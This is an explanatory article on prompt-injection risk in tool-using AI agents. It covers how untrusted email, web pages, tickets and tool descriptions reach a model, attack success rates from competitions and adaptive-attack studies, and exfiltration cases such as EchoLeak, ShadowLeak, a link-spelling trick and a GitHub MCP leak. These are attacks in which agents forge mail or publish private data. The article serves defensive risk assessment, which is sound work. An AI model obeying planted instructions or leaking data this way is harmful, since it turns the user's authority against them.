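# Qualitative risk factors for prompt injection in tool-using AI agents

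## How text becomes action in a tool-using agent

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. On each pass, the model reads the text so far and either calls a tool or finishes the task. A tool is a function that reads, changes or sends something outside the model, such as by searching an inbox, editing a file or making a payment. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that makes a model act against what its user or developer asked. A successful injection can make an agent take a bad action, whereas a chatbot that can only write would give a bad answer. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes this as a shift from incorrect text to incorrect actions.

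The harm from a prompt injection depends largely on how the developer built the agent: who can write the material it reads, which tools it has, and whose permissions those tools carry. A risk factor is a property of this kind that makes a successful injection more likely or more harmful. Developers now face such choices often. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

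### One pass through the loop

A user might ask an email agent to go through this morning's messages and draft replies to anything about Thursday's meeting. The developer's software has already given the model a system prompt (standing instructions about the agent's job) and a list of tools with a short description of each. This agent's tools let it search the inbox, open a message, save a draft and send a message. The model produces its next output from all of this text, which is called the context.

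That output is a structured call, which names a tool and gives the values to run it with, in this case an inbox search and today's date. A separate program, the host, executes the call, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. Surapani and colleagues describe the result as returning to the model as an observation that may influence what it does next. Here the observation is a list of a dozen subject lines. The host adds the list to the context and runs the model again. This time the model calls the tool that opens a message, the body of the message joins the context, and the next call might save a draft. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle into six steps. The two optional steps are a lookup in a database of reference documents and written reasoning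 before the call.

An attacker needs only the user's email address to send a message to their inbox. When the agent opens the message, it copies the attacker's text into the same context that holds the user's request. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a running series of blog posts by the developer who coined the term, gives an example from November 2023. A user asks an assistant called Marvin to summarize five recent emails, and one of the five contains instructions to forward all the user's mail to another address and then delete it.

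OpenAI later produced something close to this in its own testing. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the Atlas browser's agent mode views web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across the planted email while scanning the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. The agent could already send mail as the user, and the planted text changed only what it sent.

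Wang and colleagues sort everything that reaches the model by how far the agent can trust it. They treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because the agent does not control the environment they come from. Reference databases and training data fall in between, since most researchers treat them as safe but some study attacks that arrive through them. But all of these inputs share one context, and all of them affect the next call.

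### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker doesn't interact with the agent but plants text in a web page, email, document or tool result. The agent then retrieves it on behalf of someone else, who is usually the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection when most work on the subject assumed that the attacker was the user. The paper already listed email as a delivery route.

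Whether a piece of text is an injection depends on who wrote it as well as what it says. A request to forward a file, for example, is ordinary when the user makes it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains the difference in terms of authority. A web page's author has the right to decide what the page says, but not to redefine the task of an agent that reads it. Developers can't prevent injection by having the agent ignore everything it reads, because users often want it to act on what it finds. A user may want the agent to follow a project's configuration file, or to do one thing if a message says yes and another if it says no. Wang and colleagues found that many defenses score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing outside content, but fail on tasks where the agent needs that content to decide what to do.

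Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces definitions from a post by Willison (2024) that separates the two. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, typically to get it to write something its maker has forbidden. Prompt injection attacks an application that combines a developer's trusted text with somebody else's untrusted text, and an attack that doesn't rely on that combination isn't prompt injection. Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that two standard catalogs of AI attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, instead classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. The narrower usage seems more helpful for agents, because a filter that looks for forbidden content would not catch an innocent sentence like "forward this message."

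### Why the model has no boundary to enforce

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A careless website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL gets the database to run it. Prompt injection also makes a system treat data as an instruction, and David C grants that the two attacks look alike in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the CV.

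He still thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection has a real fix. With a parameterized query, the developer sends the database a command with gaps and sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database engine handles commands and values separately, so nothing a visitor types can become a command. A language model has no separate route for a stranger's email. It processes the email in the same way as the developer's instructions and the user's request, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far.

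Developers mark which parts of a context came from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool results less weight. But the markers are also text in the sequence. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that a passage's style affects this representation more than its markers do.

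Defenses are still useful. David C recommends marking outside content as data because this makes injection harder, and measured attack success rates differ widely between models and defenses. But he argues that detection, training and marking all try to add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that doesn't inherently have one, so a developer can lower the rate of successful attacks but cannot safely assume it is zero. He presents this as a judgment about current models, not a proof, and hedges it ("very possible", "a good chance"). OpenAI reached much the same view that month, despite having a commercial interest in saying otherwise. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing it to scams on the web.

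### The confused deputy

Instead of the SQL comparison, David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase derives from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates users' code, in a system directory. The compiler kept statistics in a file in that directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file of their own for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output wiped out the billing records.

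Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the operators. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given write. His remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use one supplied by the user for debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply.

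An email agent under injection fits the pattern. It has the user's authority to read and send mail, and text from a stranger with no such authority leads it to use that authority on the stranger's behalf. David C says "inherently" because, in his view, a language model cannot be repaired as Hardy's compiler could. *Silent Egress* (2026) helps to explain why. In the classic case the uncertainty is over which party the program is serving, whereas in an agent it is over what the legitimate party meant. Even if a developer follows Hardy exactly and gives the email agent only the capability to send mail as this user, the model still has to work out from a mass of text what to send and to whom. Capabilities would be valuable because they would limit what a misled agent could reach, but they would not stop it from being misled.

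*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an agent that lets a genuine user borrow its wider permissions. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up. An ordinary check of the employee's own permissions would prevent this. The same check would not stop the forged resignation letter, because the user is allowed to write to the chief executive.

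### Likelihood and impact

If no defense removes the problem, the remaining options are to make it rarer or less harmful. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk as a function of how likely a harmful event is and how bad its effects would be. It splits likelihood into the chance that somebody attempts the attack and the chance that an attempt does harm. For an injection, the attempt means getting text in front of the agent. An attempt does harm only if the model follows the text and the resulting action goes through.

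Who can write the content an agent reads mainly affects the likelihood of a successful injection. If an agent works only on files its owner wrote, an outsider has nowhere to put an instruction. Similarly, in an example from NIST, an organization with no database systems is not susceptible to SQL injection. The model's training and any filters on its input also mainly affect likelihood, while its tools and permissions mainly affect impact. Two email agents may be equally easy to mislead, but if one can only save drafts, its user has a chance to notice the problem before anything is sent. Code execution raises impact further because the model can compose operations that its listed tools don't provide, and persistent memory lets a single malicious message affect later sessions. A few properties don't fit neatly into either group. An outbound channel, meaning any route by which data can leave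 the system, determines both whether an attempted theft can succeed and how much data it can take. Requiring a person to approve each action lowers the chance that an injected action completes, as long as that person is paying attention.

Most published models of agent risk emphasize impact because they assume that some injections will succeed. Willison advises developers to assume that anyone who can get text into the system can trigger any action available to the model, and to limit the "blast radius" accordingly. David C defines the potential impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that standard, the main risk of the email agent is what a hostile person could do with the power to read the whole mailbox and write in the user's name, rather than a poor summary. He adds that if an organization cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may be a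 poor use for a language model.

This worst case probably overstates the harm from a typical attack, since the attacker has to work through a model that may ignore the planted text or carry it out badly. But a developer can determine it from the list of tools and permissions without estimating anything. It can also understate the harm. NIST notes that a worst-case limit for one system may fail when several risks materialize together or the same one recurs. This can happen when a misled agent sends email that other agents read.

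### Why the models are mostly qualitative

In NIST's usage, a risk model defines the factors to assess and the relationships among them. A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning outside the assessment, such as a yearly probability or a loss in dollars. A qualitative assessment uses categories such as low, moderate and high. A semi-quantitative assessment uses scales, such as 1 to 10, whose values have no meaning outside the assessment. A qualitative risk model for an agent therefore uses rules to assign a category or verdict based on properties of the agent's design. A very simple model might rate the risk as high if strangers can write to the inbox and the agent can send mail without approval.

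Designers work this way because they lack the numbers to calculate expected loss. For the email agent, they would need the probability that an attacker targets it in a given period, the probability that the attack succeeds, and the size of the loss if it does. An agent that is still being designed has no history of incidents. Attackers also respond to defenses, which NIST calls threat shifting, so a success rate measured against last year's attacks may be a poor guide to next year's. Designers do have the list of tools from the first day. When a system is only under consideration and information is "nonspecific and highly uncertain", NIST advises that a qualitative assessment with only a few factors may be appropriate.

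A qualitative scale with three or five levels puts many different agents at the same level, with no way to rank them within it. Two experts can also rate the same agent differently unless each level is clearly defined or tied to examples. NIST recommends recording the reason for every rating and using fixed tables to combine the ratings. Switching to numbers does not necessarily help, since NIST says a quantitative assessment loses much of its rigor when it contains hidden subjective judgments.

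## Who can write what the agent reads

Untrusted input is any content in the agent's context that an attacker could have written or altered. The more people who can write to a source, and the more easily they can do so, the more likely someone is to attempt an injection through it.

### The entry points

Email is probably the most open of the common sources, since anyone who knows the address can write to it for free. Calendars can be nearly as open if they accept outside invitations. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr's *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) includes a test case in which a user asks who else is coming to a networking event and the calendar entry contains the injection.

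Anyone can publish a web page cheaply, but an attack there works only if the agent visits it. An attacker may find it easier to write on a page that agents already visit, by posting a review or buying an ad. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in attacking agents, in which some of the injection points were in the sidebars and ads of mock websites.

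Only people with permission to edit or comment on a shared document can add text to it. That group is small until the owner shares the document by link. The owner may also miss an addition. Wang and colleagues found that 27 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed studied injections that are hard to notice, such as instructions hidden in an image or buried in ordinary text.

Code repositories mix text from insiders and strangers. On a typical public project, anyone with a free account can report a bug or propose a change, but a maintainer must accept a change before it enters the code. A coding agent that reviews proposed changes reads strangers' text before a maintainer has accepted it. Dziemian and colleagues' coding scenarios included injections in comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes.

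Outsiders normally can't change the description of a tool that the agent's developer wrote. But if the developer installed the tool from a public registry, the publisher wrote the description, which enters the context before the user asks for anything. This attack takes more work than sending an email, since the attacker has to publish a tool and get somebody to install it. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarizes how several AI vendors rank the authority of the channels a model reads. In these rankings, tool definitions are generally on the same level as the developer's instructions, but descriptions that arrive through the Model Context Protocol have no authority, and neither do web pages, retrieved documents, tool results or messages from other agents.

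Who writes a tool's results depends on the tool. A currency converter returns a number from the company that runs it, while a search tool returns whatever strangers have published. A designer therefore has to trace each result to the people who wrote it. The same applies to text that a user pastes into a request, which Damianakis and Psounis classify as having no authority, even though the user's own message around it has some authority. It also applies to saved memory, which may hold a stranger's text from an earlier session.

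### Private sources and known authors

A private source can still be untrusted, because limiting who can read it does not necessarily limit who can write to it. A company might give only its staff access to its customer database, but the complaint field contains whatever customers typed into a web form. An attacker can fill in that form to reach a support agent that looks up the account. Dziemian and colleagues placed injections in similar fields in their tool scenarios, with names like "message" and "review." Log files have a similar problem if a program copies visitors' text into them. Conversely, anyone can read a company's public documentation, but usually only employees can edit it.

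An open channel accepts text from anyone, and a closed channel accepts it only from known authors. Developers can narrow an open channel by filtering. For example, an email agent's host can check each sender against a list and pass on only messages from the user's colleagues. The host has to do this before the model reads the message, because if the model decides which senders to believe, the attacker's text is already in its context and can influence the decision.

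A filter of this kind can fail if an attacker forges a sender's address or takes over a colleague's account. A colleague may also forward a stranger's message or attach an outside document with no bad intent. Automated notifications are particularly hard to filter, because a code-hosting service may send an email from its own address that quotes a stranger's comment in full. The filter would pass these messages because it checks who sent them, whereas the risk depends on who wrote the text. Shared documents pose the same problem, because the owner named on the file may not be the last person who edited it. If a colleague also uses an agent, an injection could cause that agent to send an attacker's text from an address on the list.

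Filtering can also block messages the agent needs. A sales or support inbox exists to receive messages from strangers, so accepting only known authors would defeat its purpose. An agent that handles only internal scheduling might lose almost no useful messages under the same rule. It would still make sense to rate the filtered inbox as less trustworthy than a source outsiders cannot reach, for example by putting it in the middle of a three-level scale for input trust.

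### How often injections succeed

Whether a planted instruction works depends on the model, its defenses and the attacker's effort. Early attackers needed little effort. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that contestants in a 2023 direct injection competition solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days. Researchers then built benchmarks with fixed attack texts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that these texts had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025.

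Fixed attack texts are a poor test of how well a defense resists an attacker who can revise them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against injection or jailbreaking, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They used adaptive attackers, some automated and some human, who saw the result of each attempt and adjusted the next one. Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time.

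Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest of the prompt. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents doing office, travel and banking tasks, succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wording succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the search raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors. The search got past three of them at least 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts resembled routine business procedures, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages.

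These results show that a determined attacker can break a defense, but they don't measure how often ordinary attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and fed the detectors' confidence scores back to the automated search. Human contestants still did better than the software, collectively breaking every scenario in a subset where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

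In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user a reply with no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants attacked Opus 4.5 successfully at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents using general tools (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%).

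The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker usually has neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn. But the averages include beginners' failures, so a skilled attacker would presumably do better.

Hofer and colleagues studied automated attacks on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo. In their best method, one language model writes candidate injections, another scores the agent's responses, and the first refines the most promising ones. Against GPT-5, this method succeeded about 5% of the time, but over four runs it succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations. They also tried injections that a different method had optimized on a small, freely available model against other companies' models. These succeeded less than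 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An attacker who cannot practice on the target is at a disadvantage, but its size depends on which model they practice on instead. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5.

Developers' own reports from 2026 mostly give lower figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% for direct ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the indirect rate fell to 0.21% with Astra. OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, for both training and this evaluation, so Astra may do worse against a different kind of attacker.

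Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Comparing these percentages between companies would be misleading because each depends on the attacker and the tasks.

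### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, 100 attempts would give about a 19% chance, and reaching 63% would take around 475 attempts. Only hostile messages count toward *n*, no matter how many harmless ones the agent reads.

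Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% long before the 200th.

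This is probably because the average combines easy and hard cases. Injections succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and nearly always fail in others, where further attempts add little. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5 show the same effect. Injections tailored to a single combination of tasks and injections designed for general use had almost the same average success rate (4.5% and 4.7%). But the general injections succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations and the tailored ones on only about 14%, because the tailored ones kept succeeding on the same few.

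Learning has the opposite effect, because it makes later attempts better than earlier ones. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, a team of attacking agents broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts per scenario, and in 34 within 320. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the first figure would imply about 26 scenarios by attempt 320. The agents probably did better because they shared notes and could see each other's best candidates. Defenders can also learn, for example by blocking a text once they notice it.

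Attempts against different victims aren't independent either. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. If a thousand companies build email agents on the same model, an attacker who finds one text that works reliably may be able to use it against many of them. The formula is a good reason not to dismiss a 1% rate, but it can't predict how long a particular agent will run before an attack succeeds.

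### Injections found in the wild

People are already planting injections on the public web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one for every 100,000 addresses. They also cite a measurement by Google of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. An agent that visited pages at random would rarely encounter an injection, but attackers can plant them on pages they expect agents to visit.

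Some people plant injections for more modest aims than stealing data. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hide instructions in their papers to get favorable reviews from AI reviewers.

Neither web count measures how many agents read the planted text or acted on it. A web scan also misses injections in email, private documents and customer databases, so it helps little in ranking the entry points. Damianakis and Psounis list several working exploits that vendors have confirmed. One extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything, and another took over an account through an AI browser. These exploits show that real products were vulnerable, but not that criminals exploited them.

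### Better models and better attackers

If newer models rarely follow planted instructions, it might eventually matter much less who can write what the agent reads. Kurakin and colleagues reused attacks from Gray Swan's competition and report that less than 1% of them now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They also ran their own experiment to test whether this improvement holds against a better attacker.

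The evaluation has 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a user's task and an attacker tries to trigger an unrelated tool call. The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams, which propose injections and see how close each one came to succeeding. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 attempts |
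|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Against the same strong attacker and with 150 attempts, resistance rose from 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% for Gemini 4 Argon. However, Argon had a perfect score against the three weaker Gemini attackers but not against another copy of itself, so testing only with the weaker attackers would have made the problem look solved.

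The last three rows are open-weight models, which anyone can download. They do well on standard tests of ability but resist almost no injection attacks, so general capability does not seem to make a model robust. Dziemian and colleagues similarly found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to injection. They think a model's family and training matter more.

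In some respects, the experiment gave the attacker more advantages than most deployments would. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the separate defenses that Google runs around its models. The tool calls they asked for were mostly harmless, so a model's tendency to refuse harmful actions gave little protection. Their attacker also got a score after every attempt, whereas someone who plants text on a web page may never learn whether it worked. That person could still practice on a public model first, but this would help less if the target agent had extra defenses.

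An estimate of likelihood should include the choice of model, because the gap between resisting 1% of attacks and resisting 66% is large. The estimate will go out of date, though, because attackers also get access to stronger models, so an agent can become easier to attack even if nothing about it changes. Restricting who can write to a source stays effective for longer, because better injections don't help outsiders who have no way to get text into it, either directly or through someone allowed to write to it.

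## What the agent's tools can read, change and send

An attacker can use only the abilities an agent already has, so a designer can work out much of the possible harm from the list of tools. But the list has to include everything each tool can affect, not just its intended use.

### Sorting tools by effect

The risk from a tool depends partly on whether it can read sensitive data, change something outside the model, or send data out of the system. Stealing data usually requires both reading and sending. A tool that can change things can do harm without leaking any data, for example by paying a false invoice with the user's money.

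*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) used a language model to sort the 177,436 public tools mentioned earlier. Of these, 50.6% were perception tools, which read data; 13.4% were reasoning tools, which analyze it; and 36.0% were action tools, which modify something outside the model. Human experts agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time. These groups are too broad for judging injection risk, since perception includes reading both private databases and the open web, and action includes both editing a local file and emailing a stranger.

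*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) sorts tools by whether they bring in outside text, read private data or send data over the network. This grouping suits the study of data theft but leaves out tools that only change things. The harm these tools can do depends on what they change and whether anyone can undo it. Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but the number of public packages with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

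One tool can have all of these effects. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a scenario from July 2025 in which a developer's agent has access to a company's Supabase database. The developer asks for the latest support tickets, and one of them contains an attacker's instructions. The agent follows them by reading a private table of access tokens and copying it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it. Database commands alone are enough to read the stranger's text, read the secrets and write the reply. (The name "lethal trifecta" comes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) and refers to the combination of untrusted content, private data and an outbound channel.)

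A tool that writes data also sends it out if outsiders can read the place it writes to. Editing a public page, unlike editing a private note, exposes the new text to anyone who can open the page. A designer who gives each tool a single label will miss this, so it is safer to record every effect a tool can have.

### Outbound channels that designers overlook

An agent can leak data through tools that seem only to read, such as one that fetches web pages. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that when a browser requests a page, the site receives the full address and commonly logs it. An address can contain extra text, such as a name or an access key. An attacker can therefore use an injection to get the agent to put private information into an address on the attacker's site. The attacker receives that information when any program requests the address.

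The agent may not need to make a web request itself to leak data. If its answer includes a link whose address contains the data, the user sends the data by clicking the link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a phishing email led the assistant to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. If the agent instead uses the address as an image's location, the chat window requests it automatically to show the picture.

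Messaging apps do something similar when they fetch a linked page to display its title and a thumbnail. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) passed on a warning about these previews for chatbots in Slack and Discord. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* later reported that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, was vulnerable by default when used through Telegram. Users could prevent this leak by turning previews off.

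Designers can easily miss these channels because the chat window or messaging app makes the request, and neither appears on the agent's list of tools. They can also miss a channel that looks internal. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without asking for approval. Opening such an email could load images from an attacker's site, even though only the user received it.

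In *Silent Egress*, four eBay researchers tested how often an agent leaks data through a web request. They built the agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, and put a secret in its context. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, and the software automatically added the page's title, description and text to the context. The researchers hid an instruction to leak the secret on the page. They varied where they hid it, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

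The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those cases, its answer to the user looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, it never contacted the server. Asking for the secret in pieces made each request look less suspicious, but the attack failed more often because the model had to get more steps right.

The researchers also tested defenses in one of the combinations. A system prompt that told the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%, and marking the page as untrusted had no effect. A rule that limited the tool to approved domains blocked every attempt, even though the model tried to leak data in all 30 runs.

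The 88% figure probably overstates the risk for current products, because the researchers chose conditions that favored the attacker and tested a single small model. The researchers suggest that stronger models might leak more because they follow instructions more reliably, but didn't test any. The domain rule's advantage is more likely to carry over to other agents, because the rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment. However, the attacker's site in this experiment was clearly not on the approved list, and a real attacker may find a way to use one that is.

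### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot limited which domains could supply images, but researchers at Aim Labs got around the limit. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains the flaw, CVE-2025-32711. The untrusted source was email, which anyone could send to an employee. The private data came from Copilot's search, which covered the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that Copilot could not send email on its own, so it would have looked read-only to someone who checked just its tools. Data could leave through images displayed in the chat window.

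The planted email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a work topic and the search retrieved it. Ravia's team made retrieval more likely by writing one long email that matched many common questions. Copilot followed the instructions in the email and put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. The chat window tried to load the image without the employee clicking anything.

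Microsoft had a safeguard at each stage. A classifier looked for injections but missed this email because it read like instructions to a human employee. A filter removed outside links and images but did not recognize a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams domain, had a service that could fetch other addresses. That service forwarded the request, including the data in it, to the attacker's server. Classifier errors like this one are hard to rule out in general, whereas the other two failures were gaps in ordinary software that Microsoft could close.

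Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on June 11, and knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

The same work describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail and the web. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser. Its discoverers, quoted in The Record, said a business customer would have found the theft nearly impossible to detect because the customer's own network showed no trace of it.

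### Why vendors close the channel

Vendors usually respond to a disclosed leak by closing the outbound channel. GitLab's fix for a flaw that became public in May 2025 restricted its assistant's links and images to trusted domains, and Salesforce later did much the same. Amazon stopped its Q assistant from displaying links at all. Willison, who has collected many such cases, thinks the outbound channel is generally the easiest of the three elements to restrict without making the product much less useful. People want an assistant to read their email and search their files, but few would miss images from unknown sites. A rule about addresses also gives the same result each time, so a vendor can test it more thoroughly than a model's resistance to injections.

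In June 2026, OpenAI released an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outbound requests. The mode does not stop injections from reaching the model, so planted text can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was not for everyone because it removes some useful functions.

Lists of approved domains often include some that attackers can use to collect data. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive data. The list for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site that lets anyone record incoming requests. The list for Anthropic's Claude Cowork included Anthropic's own domain, where an attacker with an account could collect uploaded files.

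Another method is to check whether the agent made up the address. OpenAI's crawler keeps a list of addresses it has found on the web. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that ChatGPT opens these freely but treats a newly constructed address as unsafe. When OpenAI detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it asks the user to confirm the request or blocks it. Embrace The Red considers the problem unsolved but says attacks have become more complex.

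Anthropic used a similar rule for Claude's web tool, which could open only addresses from the user, from search results or from pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul defeated this rule with a site whose pages had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing which links to follow. It had not made up any of the addresses, but each choice among 26 links conveyed about 4.7 bits of information (log<sub>2</sub> 26). Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

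### How harmless tools form a harmful path

In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft supplied both the assistant and the services it searched. Many agents instead combine tools from unrelated developers, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. The host connects to each server through a separate client and gives the model a single list of their tools. When the model chooses a tool, the host sends the call to the right server. Zhao and colleagues point out that MCP does nothing to stop text from one tool from influencing a call to another.

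Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. A web reader exposes the agent to strangers' text but gives it no secrets. A file reader gives it secrets but no way to send them. With only an email tool, the agent sends only what somebody asks it to. If one agent has all three, instructions on a web page can get it to read a private file and email the contents to an attacker. Testing the tools one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each works as its developer intended.

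GitHub's official MCP server alone can expose an agent to untrusted text, give it access to sensitive data and let it send that data out. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration with a user who had one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone with an account could post issues on the public repository. The agent could read the private repositories, which held the sensitive data, and propose changes to the public one, where anyone could read them. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it found the planted one, read the private repositories and published details that included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

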